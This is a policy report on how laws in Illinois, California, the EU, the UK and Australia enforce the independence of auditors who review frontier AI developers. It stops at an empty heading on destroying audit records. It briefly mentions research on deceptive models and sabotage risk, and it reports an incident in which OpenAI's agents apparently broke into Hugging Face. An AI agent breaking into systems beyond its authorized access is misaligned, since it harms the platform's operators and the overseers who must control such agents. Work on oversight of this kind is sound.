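# Enforcing the independence of third-party auditors of frontier AI developers

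## What is a third-party audit of an AI developer, and what does independence require?

A third-party audit of an AI developer is an outside body's examination of the company's safety practices or legal compliance, summarized in a signed report. This report concerns frontier developers, the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Statutes define frontier developers by the computing power they use in training, and "large" ones by revenue or spending. Much of what outsiders would want to know about their models is confidential, and some of it probably should be, because a detailed description of a safeguard also helps anyone who wants to get around it. An auditor examines the confidential material so that others can rely on its conclusions without seeing the material themselves.

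A third-party audit fails if the auditor's conclusions can be bought, or if people have good reason to suspect that they can. The 2026 audit bills in Illinois, California and Congress therefore all call for independence. But enforcing it is harder than it looks, because the usual way of arranging an audit makes the auditor beholden to the audited company from the start.

### Who does what

*We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, an article by the AI auditing firm BABL AI, sets out the five roles in ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work outside ordinary financial audits. The responsible party owns what is being examined, and a measurer or evaluator measures it against a set of criteria. The engaging party commissions the audit, the practitioner performs it, and the intended users read the result.

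A frontier developer typically holds three of the five roles: it owns the models, commissions the outside assessor, and does most of the measuring. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, describes internal teams that assess both what a model can do and how well the safeguards work, with third parties as a possible complement. ISAE 3000 doesn't require the developer to hold all three roles, so a regulator or another third party could commission the assessor instead.

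The specialised workforce for auditing frontier AI is small, probably a few hundred full-time people, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the fullest account of it. The paper is a proposal, and many of its several dozen authors work at organisations that evaluate AI models, so they have some stake in there being more auditing. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models and reviews developers' risk assessments, had between 21 and 50 staff. Apollo Research, which mainly looks for deceptive behaviour in models, had 15 to 20. Philanthropists and the developers themselves pay for most of the work. Brundage and colleagues guess, with what they call very high uncertainty, that a limited engagement of a few weeks or months costs $300,000 to $600,000, and a deeper one $1 million or more.

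Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, with a redacted or summarised version for the public. Anthropic has proposed a more open framework, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes in its bill analysis *SB 813* (2026). Under it, the evaluator would publish its own review of the developer's risk report and, except for confidential information, could generally write what it liked, including about the developer's conduct during the review.

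### Three jobs that go by one name

People use "audit" loosely for different kinds of work. The most common is testing a model. The tester sends the model requests through a programming interface, sometimes using a version without its usual safeguards, to find out whether it can, say, write working code for a cyberattack. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments in this sense, as evaluations that confirm or add evidence to the developer's claims about capabilities and safeguards. Such a test can inform an audit, but on its own it covers only the model and not the company.

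Checking compliance means asking whether a company did what a statute requires, or what it promised in its published safety framework, the document that explains how it will assess and contain catastrophic risks. The evidence is mostly staff interviews and internal documents such as risk assessments, decision logs, and incident reports. Examples are still scarce, but METR did a similar review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR looked at the company's method, its evaluation results, and its descriptions of deployment and safeguards. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits to reach the lowest of the four levels of assurance they propose.

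An incident investigation works back from something that has gone wrong to its cause, as METR did in 2026 after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The investigator needs logs from a particular period, and by then the developer may be facing lawsuits or regulators who will read the findings.

The terms are not yet settled. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" for confirming a specific claim and "evaluation" for measuring a system or an organisation, and they want an audit to do both. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), at Carnegie Mellon University, separate "assurance" from audits, though they also want a third party to do it, to prevent conflicts of interest. The differences between these jobs matter for enforcement because each brings different temptations. A tester can please the client by not trying very hard to draw out a dangerous capability,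 which leaves little trace, whereas a compliance auditor must accept or reject a record that stays on file.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

Independence means freedom from interests, ties and pressures that would bias the auditor's judgement, or would appear to an informed outsider to do so. Both parts of this definition come from the international ethics code for accountants (2024 edition, available from the professional body ACCA). "Independence of mind" is a state of mind that lets someone reach a conclusion without influences that compromise professional judgement. "Independence in appearance" means avoiding circumstances so significant that a reasonable and informed third party would probably conclude that the auditor's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had been compromised.

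An auditor can be independent in mind but not in appearance, or in appearance but not in mind. One who owns shares in the developer may write an honest report but still fails on appearance. Another may have no ties to the developer but have secretly decided to go easy on it in the hope of a job there. Independence rules concentrate on appearance largely because an enforcer with the right powers can inspect a share register but not an auditor's mind. The rules forbid circumstances that tend to compromise honest judgement, so the enforcer doesn't have to prove that an auditor's judgement was actually compromised.

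The code's hypothetical third party need not be an accountant but must be impartial and know enough to judge the auditor's conclusions. Real people who fit this description may be hard to find in AI. Brundage and colleagues note that many frontier AI experts hold equity in frontier AI companies, so people who know enough to judge an audit often have a financial stake in the industry.

### The five threats

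The accountants' code sorts threats to independence into five categories, and warns that one circumstance can fall into several of them.

A self-interest threat arises when a financial or other interest may inappropriately influence the auditor's judgement. For example, a lead auditor who used to work for the developer may still hold its shares. In most industries the auditor would sell them, but many frontier developers are private companies, and a former employee may have no quick way to sell. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company under audit and have other team members disclose theirs. They defend this compromise by arguing that excluding every shareholder could leave too few qualified people.

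Self-review is the danger that auditors will not properly assess their own earlier work, or that of colleagues. For example, an evaluator might help a developer build a filter that blocks requests about biological weapons, then a year later sign a report on whether the developer's safeguards, including that filter, are adequate. The danger can also arise in ordinary security testing, where testers customarily find a weakness, help to fix it and test again. Brundage and colleagues admire this practice as proof that an adversarial attitude can coexist with collaboration, but an auditor whose advice the company has followed has a reason to think that the advice worked.

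Advocacy means promoting the client's position to the point where the auditor's objectivity suffers. An evaluator that vouched for a model's safety at its launch, or lobbied legislators alongside the developer, would find it awkward to report a serious fault later. The definition does not cover an auditor that had campaigned publicly against the developer. The code's general duty of objectivity, which rules out bias of any sort, would have to cover that case.

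Familiarity is the risk that a long or close relationship with a client makes an auditor too sympathetic to it or too accepting of its work. This is almost bound to happen in a field of a few hundred specialists who move between developers and evaluators. An auditor may have to question a safety team she recently left. The standard safeguard is a cooling-off period. According to the same committee's analysis, *AB 1405* (2025), California's AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months. Brundage and colleagues worry that long bans would be prohibitive in so small a field. They suggest letting a developer's recent employees work on an audit as subcontractors with a narrow technical task, while someone else leads.

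The last threat to independence is intimidation, where actual or perceived pressure deters the auditor from acting objectively. In accounting, the typical pressure is the threat of dismissal over a disagreement. An AI developer can apply stronger pressure by letting an evaluator know that early access to the next model depends on how the current report turns out. Brundage and colleagues describe this pressure as implicit, because evaluators depend on cooperative relations for future access and may soften or withhold findings that put those relations at risk.

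Auditors judge a threat to be at an acceptable level if a reasonable and informed third party would probably agree that they still comply with the code's principles. If it is not, the code requires them to remove the circumstance that causes the threat, apply safeguards that reduce it to an acceptable level, or turn down the work.

### The client chooses, pays and controls access

Old shareholdings and friendships can compromise an auditor no matter who hires or pays it. The usual arrangement adds further pressure because the developer picks the auditor, pays its fee and decides what it may see. Each developer negotiates its own contracts, which are mostly private and set the price, the scope of the work and whether the auditor may publish.

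AEF-1, an early standard for evaluators of frontier AI, forbids fees that depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues think this is necessary but far from sufficient, because an auditor on a flat fee still knows that next year's contract depends on this year's findings. Financial auditing limits this problem by treating a client as a threat to independence when it supplies more than a set share of the firm's income, typically 10% or 15%. If every client pays the same, a firm needs at least seven clients to keep each below 15%, and eleven to keep each below 10%. There are few frontier developers, so an audit firm would need other lines of business, or the threshold would have to be higher.

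Legislators have tended to make an exception for the auditor's fee. As introduced, AB 1405 barred an auditor from having any financial interest in the audited company except one "necessary for the performance of the audit", and the fee is the clearest example of such an interest.

Other ways of paying auditors have been proposed. Insurers could pay, since they lose money when they misjudge a risk, or a regulator could pay from a fund raised by an industry levy. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start. This would make an auditor less dependent on any single developer, but hardly less dependent on developers as a group. Brundage and colleagues find little empirical evidence on any of these payment arrangements and decline to recommend one.

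Changing who pays for an audit would also leave the developer in control of access. An evaluator funded entirely by charitable grants has no fee to lose, but it still cannot do its work if the developer stops letting it in. Philanthropic funding is therefore not proof of independence. A legal right of access would do more to counter this pressure, as would a rule that prevented the developer from choosing its own auditor.

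### Honest auditors who get it wrong

An auditor with no ties to the developer could spend three weeks testing a model, sincerely report no sign that it can help with new kinds of cyberattack, and still be wrong.

One possible reason is a lack of skill. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, prompting them as a user would. Such a test could miss a good deal about a model that works through long tasks with software tools. The accountants' code makes competence a separate principle from objectivity. In the summer of 2026, the European Commission was still gathering expert opinion on both the independence and the qualifications it should expect of outside evaluators.

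The other reason is a lack of access. According to Brundage and colleagues, at the end of 2025 evaluators rarely if ever saw training data or the internal workings of a model, and they seldom had more than a few weeks. Some developers switched to a weaker version of a model when their servers were busy without telling the testers, who then unknowingly evaluated the wrong version. At the lowest assurance level, even a careful audit relies largely on unverified statements from the company and cannot detect deliberate concealment.

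A wrong report is therefore weak evidence of a dishonest one. If enforcers punished every mistaken conclusion as a breach of independence, they would deter honest auditors, but if they always accepted the explanation that the company withheld information, dishonest auditors could routinely use it as an excuse. Part of the answer is to require auditors to record what the company refused to show them, so that an auditor who leaves out a refusal has to explain the omission. Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditing standards already provide.

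### Three routes to enforcement

If breaching auditor independence rules is a criminal offence, a public prosecutor can charge an individual auditor, the audit firm or, if the law is broad enough, the developer that applied the pressure. The prosecutor must prove the breach beyond reasonable doubt, and conviction brings a fine or imprisonment. If the offence depends on what the auditor knew or intended, the prosecutor must also prove that state of mind, which is the part of independence that outsiders find hardest to see.

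Professional discipline relies on a body that has authority over a profession's members and can act against those who break its code. The body usually needs to show only that a breach is more likely than not. Sanctions range from a reprimand or a fine to exclusion from practice. This requires a profession with members, a code and a tribunal, and exclusion hurts only where people need membership to work.

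Under licensing, a regulator decides in advance which bodies may audit, and acts mainly against the organisation by suspending or revoking its approval. It generally applies a civil or administrative standard of proof, which is lower than the criminal standard. The regulator may rely on accreditation, in which an authorised body formally finds that the auditor meets a published standard. Registration is a lighter form that puts an auditor on a public list with little or no test of competence at entry, though removal from the list can still be a real sanction. SB 813, as it stood before the California committee in July 2026, would require a state commission to write the removal procedures, and the grounds it must consider include conduct that "reasonably calls into question" an auditor's integrity, objectivity or competence.

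## What do current laws do about an auditor who is not independent?

By September 2026, two American states had passed laws on the independence of AI auditors, and each had left out much of what the other covered. Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an auditor every year and can fine a developer whose auditor is not independent, but its law has no penalty for the auditor. California will be able to remove an auditor from a public register, but it doesn't require frontier developers to hire one, and the register rules include no penalty for a developer that pressures its auditor. Neither state made a breach of independence a crime. The European Union has a stricter definition of independence in a voluntary code, but its fines also fall mainly on the companies being examined.

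### Illinois regulates the hiring

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, requires a yearly audit by an independent third party. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the law firm Skadden, describes this as a significant step beyond the frontier AI laws of California and New York. The Act covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. The audits start on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first meets these thresholds, whichever comes later.

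The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Act, which covers the developer's published safety framework, the transparency reports for new models, and a ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The audit does not cover the duty to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, because that duty is in another section. However, the framework the auditor examines must describe how the developer responds to incidents.

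The Illinois General Assembly wrote two specific rules on independence. A large frontier developer may not retain an auditor if either of them has a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. The auditor must also follow generally accepted auditing standards and have demonstrated competence. Its report must list the people who worked on the audit and disclose any conflicts of interest they had.

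The Act defines neither "independent" nor "financial interest", so much depends on how a court would read them. An audit firm that owns shares in the developer plainly has a financial interest. A small evaluator that earns nine-tenths of its income from one developer would probably pass, because it owns no part of the company and the Act expressly allows the auditor's fee, even though the accountants' code would treat so large a client as a threat to independence. It is also unclear whether shares held by a member of the audit team would disqualify the firm. The ban applies to "the third party", which will normally be a firm, while the Act deals with the team's conflicts by requiring the report to disclose them. An individual's shareholding therefore seems to require only disclosure, unless the Attorney General can persuade a court that the word "independent" rules it out.

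The Act has no specific rules for auditors who review their own earlier work, recently left the developer, or are negotiating for a job there. Evaluators have most reason to fear pressure through the developer's control of early access to its next model. The rule on fees doesn't cover this, because access is not a payment. Illinois does give the auditor a legal right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. That should make it harder for the developer to withhold information from an unwelcome auditor during the audit, but the developer still decides whom to hire the following year.

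### The auditor pays no penalty in Illinois

The Act's penalties apply to "a large frontier developer" that fails to meet any of several requirements, including having a third party perform the independent audit. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can sue for it, and the Act gives private parties no right to sue. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, notes that New York's RAISE Act contains the same express bar on private suits.

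Some rules in the Illinois Act are worded as duties on the auditor, who "shall" follow auditing standards and "shall" produce a report with the listed contents. But the Act attaches no penalty to these duties, and Illinois has no register from which it could remove an AI auditor. The Act leaves other law in place, so an auditor who lied might still face a fraud claim or a suit from the developer for breach of contract, though a developer that got the flattering report it wanted is unlikely to sue.

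It is not certain that a developer is liable for hiring a conflicted auditor. The list of violations includes failing to have a third party perform an independent audit "as required by subsection (d)", which contains the rules on financial interests and fees. A developer could argue that an audit did take place, and that hiring the wrong firm is not itself on the list. The Attorney General could reply that an audit by a firm with a stake in the developer is not the independent audit that subsection (d) requires, which is probably the better argument.

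An auditor could also hide its stake from the developer. The ban on financial interests does not require that the developer knew about them, so on a literal reading the developer would be liable and the auditor would not. The Attorney General could take the deception into account, since the penalty depends on severity, but could pursue only the developer under the Act.

The Act also sets no penalty for an auditor who writes a dishonest report, whether or not the developer knows the report is false. Suppose an auditor certifies compliance while knowing that the developer has ignored its own framework. If the developer also knows this and publishes a summary repeating the claim, it has made a false statement about its compliance and faces the penalty. The Act exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, which would protect a developer that had honestly relied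 on the report.

The Act does cover audit firms as employers. It amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to bar employers from retaliating against an employee who in good faith discloses a violation of the new law. This could protect a junior auditor who told the Attorney General that her firm had accepted shares from the developer. The Act's more detailed protections, such as the anonymous reporting channel, would not cover her because they apply to developers' employees.

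### Illinois officials receive the redacted report

The developer receives the audit report first. Within 30 days it must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the Act. If either office asks for access to the report, the Act again provides for access "with redactions". The developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow.

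Elsewhere, though, the Act exempts from public-records requests "any unredacted version" of an audit report held by either office, along with any of the auditor's working papers that either office receives. So the drafters expected officials to hold such documents at least sometimes. The developer must also keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years, which would be an odd requirement if no official could ever ask for it. The most likely explanation is that the Attorney General could obtain the report in an investigation or a lawsuit, although the Act itself gives no right to see it on request.

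The public should be able to read the conflicts an auditor discloses, because the grounds for redaction would rarely justify redacting them. An undisclosed conflict would not appear in any version of the report, so an investigator would want the auditor's notes and correspondence to find it. However, the Act allows the developer to restrict note-taking and copying and to insist that the auditor review material on the developer's premises. There may be good security reasons for these restrictions, but they could leave little for anyone to inspect afterwards.

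### California regulates the auditor

Governor Gavin Newsom approved two further laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, in September 2026. According to the legal news service MLex (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic backed both, as they had backed the Illinois Act, but said they would prefer a federal standard. The software industry group BSA objected that California was creating an auditing regime before it had the infrastructure to support one. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would override new state obligations on third-party auditing, but it had not advanced by then.

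From January 1, 2029, AB 1405 forbids anyone to offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. To register, an applicant supplies contact details, a description of its services in no more than 500 words, a list of any accreditations, and an account of the standards it applies. The statute doesn't require applicants to pass a test of competence, and the agency must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

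AB 1405's rules that apply after registration are more demanding and cover much more than the two in Illinois. An auditor may not take an audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other relationship that "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence or objectivity. This is close to the accountants' idea of independence in appearance. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't by itself count against the auditor. The bill doesn't expressly ban fees that depend on the result, but these would be hard to defend under the general rule.

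The self-review rule forbids an audit that would require the auditor to evaluate something it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the client. An evaluator that built a developer's filter for requests about biological weapons could never audit that filter. An evaluator that only recommended a change to the filter might be allowed to audit it, depending on how the agency interprets "materially designed".

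The Legislature weakened AB 1405's rules on jobs before passing it, dropping a 12-month ban on auditors joining a company they had audited. As enacted, the bill bars an individual from seeking, negotiating for or accepting a job with the audited company only while taking part in the audit, so an auditor can open talks the day after it ends. An audit firm also may not assign anyone who worked for the client in the previous 12 months and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit, but other recent employees can take part. Allowing them to do so is probably sensible in such a small field. The loss of the ban on later employment is harder to justify on those grounds, because it leaves auditors free to be lenient in the hope of a later job offer.

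The auditor must also exercise impartial judgement in reaching and reporting its conclusions, and must sign a dated statement that the audit met the statute's requirements. The report must describe any material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. An earlier draft by the California Legislature (2025) explicitly banned knowingly making a material misrepresentation in an audit report, but the final text does not. A knowing lie would still breach the duty of impartial judgement, but the agency would have to argue from that broad standard instead of a specific prohibition.

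### How an auditor loses its place on the register

Enforcement under AB 1405 begins with a complaint. Any natural person can report misconduct through the agency's website, and the statute prohibits retaliation against an auditor's own staff for doing so. The agency "may" then investigate and obtain the information it reasonably needs, but it isn't required to investigate. The statute doesn't provide for routine inspections of auditors. Audit reports go to the client, and the auditor has no duty to file them with the state or publish them, so outsiders may see little that they could report.

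If the agency finds a violation, it can remove the auditor from the register after giving written notice and a reasonable chance to "cure or contest" the removal. It is unclear how an auditor would cure a past conflict. Selling its shares in the developer, for example, would help with the next audit but leave last year's report compromised. The Legislature left the procedure to the agency and let it adopt further professional standards on independence, so the agency's regulations may matter as much as the statute.

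The agency can also refer a case to the Attorney General or another enforcement authority. AB 1405 sets no fine or prison term, so the Attorney General would have to rely on another law, such as California's general law against unfair business practices. The Attorney General would also need another law to penalize an auditor who never registers or who keeps working after removal. Both would break AB 1405's ban on unregistered auditing, but the agency's powers to investigate and remove auditors apply only to those who are registered.

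The statute treats a licensed accountant or accounting firm as meeting its independence rules if they comply with California's accountancy law and with the professional code and attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. If the agency decides that an accountant in good standing has violated the statute, it must notify the California Board of Accountancy, which licenses accountants. The board then investigates under its own procedures and reports its findings and actions to the agency.

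Two firms that commit the same breach could therefore go before different bodies. A specialist evaluator would risk its place on the register, while an accounting firm would answer to a board that can act against its licence to practise accountancy. The wording leaves it unclear whether the agency could also remove the accounting firm from the register, and how the agency is supposed to decide that an accountant broke the rules before the board has investigated.

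None of this applies to the developer. If a developer offers the lead auditor a job during an audit and she starts negotiating, she and her firm have broken the rules, but the developer has not. In Illinois, the developer is the only party to the audit that can be fined, but no specific rule there prohibits it from making the offer either.

### SB 813 creates a title that developers can ignore

California's other new law gives the same agency until January 1, 2028 to set up a process for designating "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), which are AI auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI models. An earlier version of the bill would have given this task to a new state commission.

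SB 813 requires the agency to write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, and lists six matters that the procedures must take into account:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in the IVO's application, audit reports or disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- inadequate documentation
- conduct that reasonably calls its integrity, objectivity or competence into question
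- lapses in cybersecurity

The list is wider than anything in the Illinois Act, and it includes the false audit reports that AB 1405 no longer mentions by name. But these are matters for the agency to consider, and none leads automatically to suspension. A conflict of interest counts only if it impairs independence, although the clause on conduct could cover some conflicts that only appear to impair it. An IVO must also report each year on changes in its governance or funding that bear on its independence, so the agency would get at least some information without waiting for a complaint.

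An IVO may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but the fee may not depend on the result. It must have no operational or management dependence on that company and must reach its conclusions free from the company's control. An organisation that lost its designation would lose only the title, since neither law stops it from continuing to audit as an ordinary registered auditor, and SB 813 expressly does not require developers to engage an IVO or undergo an audit. The loss will harm an auditor only if developers, insurers or other states start to insist on IVOs.

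SB 813 as enacted also gives developers less legal protection for a favourable audit than its earlier drafts did. In early drafts, certification gave a developer a defence against lawsuits over harm caused by its model. A later draft reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Under the enacted law, an audit that follows the identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. Developers therefore have less reason to shop for a lenient auditor, but also less reason to hire an IVO.

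### Would California's register cover an Illinois audit?

Most of the companies that must be audited under the Illinois Act have their headquarters in California. If the Illinois audits count as "covered AI audits" under AB 1405, the two laws would fill some of each other's gaps, because an auditor that broke California's independence rules while working under the Illinois Act could lose its registration.

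AB 1405 defines a covered AI audit as one that assesses internal controls, processes or systems "that are necessary for compliance with state law", but it doesn't define "state law". In a California statute, the phrase would ordinarily mean California law. Another clause supports that reading by requiring auditors to give the agency a list of the "California laws or regulations" under which they conduct covered audits. On that reading, an audit that Illinois requires is not a covered audit.

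A reasonable counterargument is that the definition depends on what the auditor examines, not on which state ordered the audit. California already requires large frontier developers to write, follow and publish a safety framework, much as Illinois will. An auditor checking a company's framework for Illinois would therefore be assessing controls that the company also needs to comply with California law.

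Another clause in AB 1405 may exempt Illinois audits. The bill is not to "affect the conduct of any audit" required under another statute that becomes operative before the "effective dates" of California's own rules. The Illinois audit duty begins on January 1, 2028, a year before California bans unregistered auditing. Illinois audits are therefore exempt if the "effective dates" are those on which the register's rules begin to apply. This clause doesn't exempt them if the phrase means the day the statute itself takes effect, normally January 1, 2027 for a California law passed in 2026. The plural "dates" slightly favours the first reading.

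The California register probably doesn't cover Illinois audits, though the agency could address the question in its regulations. Even if it did cover them, the first round of Illinois audits will take place in 2028, before the register has to exist. If an auditor wrote a dishonest report on a San Francisco developer that year, neither state's new audit law would penalize the auditor.

### California once voted to fine auditors

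An earlier California bill would have made auditors liable. SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), passed both houses in August 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to retain an independent auditor every year from 2026, and it stated that an auditor "shall not knowingly make a material misrepresentation" in the report.

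The bill would have let the Attorney General sue an auditor who broke its audit rules intentionally or with reckless disregard. It set civil penalties of up to $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for a later one, and $10 million in total for related violations. It left the detailed rules on independence to the Government Operations Agency, which would have had to issue binding regulations to protect the integrity and independence of audits. The same penalties would have applied to an auditor who intentionally or recklessly broke those regulations. The Attorney General could also have read the unredacted audit report on request, which Illinois does not provide for.

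The sanction against auditors was carelessly drafted. The penalty clause singled out violations of paragraph (6), which dealt with the developer's duty to publish the report, while the ban on misrepresentation was in paragraph (7). This error probably did not affect liability, because a knowing misrepresentation is intentional and the clause also covered intentional breaches of the other paragraphs. A second error was more of a problem because the $50,000 figure, read literally, applied to a first violation of Section 22604, which concerned the operators of large computing clusters. The California Legislature almost certainly meant the figure to cover auditors as well, but an auditor's lawyer could have argued otherwise.

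Two years later, California enacted a register without the fines, and Illinois enacted the yearly audit without any penalty for auditors.

### The European code defines independence more strictly

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", roughly the companies that American statutes call frontier developers. These providers can use the code of practice on general-purpose AI to show that they comply. The European Commission says the code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the small number of providers of the most advanced models. Signing the code is voluntary. A provider may demonstrate compliance by other appropriate means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

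Signatories to the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) must have qualified independent external evaluators assess their models, according to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The Code defines an independent external evaluator as one with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the signatory or its subsidiaries or associates. The evaluator must also reach its conclusions free from the signatory's control, with protections that include contractual safeguards and suitable conflict-of-interest policies.

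The European definition is stricter than the American ones because it covers "financial" dependence. Illinois forbids a financial interest, so an evaluator that gets all its income from one developer's fees can probably still qualify. It would have trouble qualifying under the European definition. California's definition of an independent IVO closely resembles the European one but refers only to "operational or management dependence". California's law separately requires that financial relationships not affect the IVO's judgement.

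Despite the strict definition, a signatory can go without external evaluators if its model is already proven comparably safe, or if it cannot secure any after reasonable efforts, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary. The more strictly the Commission interprets financial dependence, the fewer evaluators will qualify, and the more easily a provider can say that it looked and found none. That might well be true, since so few specialist evaluators exist.

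The code's duties fall on its signatories, so an evaluator that conceals a conflict of interest doesn't breach the code. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. Its fines under Article 101 of the AI Act apply to the model's provider and can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider that used a compromised evaluator wouldn't automatically be fined, but it would have departed from the code and would need another way to show that it had met its duties under the Act.

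### Experts and platform auditors under EU law

The Commission may also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf under Article 92 of the AI Act, so the developer does not always choose the evaluator. The criteria in Article 68 require these experts to be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, not just the company under examination. That would exclude someone who consults for a rival developer. Here too, the Act's fines apply to the provider, for example if it refuses access to the model. If an expert turned out to have a conflict of interest, the obvious remedy would be for the Commission to stop using that expert.

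The EU's Digital Services Act has more detailed rules for auditors. Article 37 requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for a yearly independent audit. The audit firm must not have provided other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must commit not to provide them for 12 months afterwards. It may not audit the same company for more than ten consecutive years or accept a fee that depends on the result.

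The main fines, of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, fall on the platform. But the Commission can also demand information about a suspected infringement from the audit firm. Under Article 74, it can fine the firm up to 1% of its annual income or turnover for intentionally or negligently giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. An audit firm that broke the independence rules but admitted it when asked would not incur this fine.

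## Would criminal offences protect auditor independence?

Criminal offences would probably do little to stop AI auditors from having conflicts of interest, but a few narrow offences could deter auditors and developers from hiding those conflicts. The United Kingdom and Australia make it a crime to audit a company's accounts without being independent, but prosecutors in both countries seem to rarely use the offence. The most famous criminal case against an auditor, the prosecution of Arthur Andersen after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, was about shredding documents rather than a lack of independence.

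A legislature could make it a crime to audit while not independent, sign a misleading report, destroy audit records, or pressure or bribe an auditor. These offences differ in the evidence they leave and in the state of mind prosecutors have to prove.

### Auditing while not independent

The UK's *Companies Act 2006* bars people from auditing a company if they are its officers or employees, or the partners or employees of such a person. Section 1214 extends the ban to ties with the company's parent, subsidiaries and sister companies, and lets ministers add other connections by regulation. An auditor who comes under the ban during their term must resign at once and tell the company why. Section 1215 makes it an offence to keep auditing while barred or to fail to notify the company.

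The prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the auditor knew about the tie, but auditors have a defence if they can show that they did not know, and had no reason to believe, that the ban applied to them. The penalty is a fine, with no prison term. The fine has no upper limit in the higher courts, and anyone who carries on after a conviction faces a further fine for each day.

The short list of banned ties makes the offence fairly easy to prove, but it leaves a lot out. It does not cover a lead auditor who is negotiating for a job with the company, or an audit firm that earns most of its income from that company, because neither is the company's employee. Parliament also removed the criminal sanctions when it applied these rules to the auditors of local public bodies in 2014, as the official note *Effect of lack of independence* records.

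Australia's *Corporations Act 2001* covers far more. A conflict exists if an auditor cannot exercise impartial judgement, or if a reasonable person who knew all the facts would think so, which makes independence in appearance a matter of criminal law. Auditors break section 324CA if they know of a conflict and don't take all reasonable steps to end it as soon as possible. They commit a separate breach if the conflict remains after seven days and they haven't told the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the companies regulator.

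An auditor can break section 324CA without knowing about the conflict if a reasonable quality control system would have revealed it. For this offence, the Act applies strict liability to the existence of the conflict, so the prosecutor must prove that the conflict existed, but not that the auditor knew or suspected it. The auditor has a defence if there were reasonable grounds to believe that its quality controls were adequate for a practice of its size and type. A 20-person AI evaluator could presumably meet that test with much simpler checks than a global accounting firm would need.

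Strict liability gives a firm a reason to ask its staff what shares they own, whereas a firm is safer not asking if prosecutors must prove that it knew about a conflict. The Australian rule also gives partners a reason to watch each other, because a partner can be guilty when another partner knew of a conflict and the firm failed to act, subject to the same defence.

The Act also requires auditors to report themselves to ASIC even if doing so would incriminate them, but prosecutors can't use an individual's notice as evidence against that person unless it was false or misleading. Once a public company's auditor has given notice, the appointment ends after 21 days unless the auditor gives a further notice or ASIC allows longer. A conflicted auditor's appointment can therefore end long before any trial.

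The fines are small. The law firm Sydney Criminal Lawyers puts the maximum fine for a member of an audit firm who breaks the general independence requirement at 30 penalty units, which it values at A$6,300. The unit's value has since risen, but the fine would still be tiny compared with the US$300,000 or more that Brundage and colleagues guess a limited AI audit costs.

### Signing a misleading report

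Section 507 of the Companies Act 2006 makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly cause an audit report to include anything "misleading, false or deceptive in a material particular". The offence doesn't depend on the auditor's ties to the company, so an auditor who secretly owns shares in the client but signs an accurate report has not committed it.

According to ICAEW's *Audit-related provisions*, a guide from the main professional body for accountants in England and Wales, the maximum penalty is an unlimited fine, and the government considers recklessness a very high hurdle. Auditors must have been aware of a risk and personally known that it was unreasonable to take it. This protects auditors who were merely careless, but it also requires prosecutors to have good evidence of what the auditor was thinking.

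Section 507 also covers auditors who knowingly or recklessly leave out certain required statements, including a statement that they failed to obtain necessary information and explanations. An equivalent offence would suit AI audits, and California's legislators could attach it to AB 1405's duty to report material gaps in evidence or access.

Section 507's definition of who can commit the offence would be harder to copy. The offence applies only to individuals eligible to be the company's auditor, which in the UK means members of a recognised supervisory body who qualify under its rules. AI auditing has no such body. A legislature could instead cover the person who signs the report, or everyone listed in it as having worked on it, since Illinois already requires a list of names.

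### Destroying audit records

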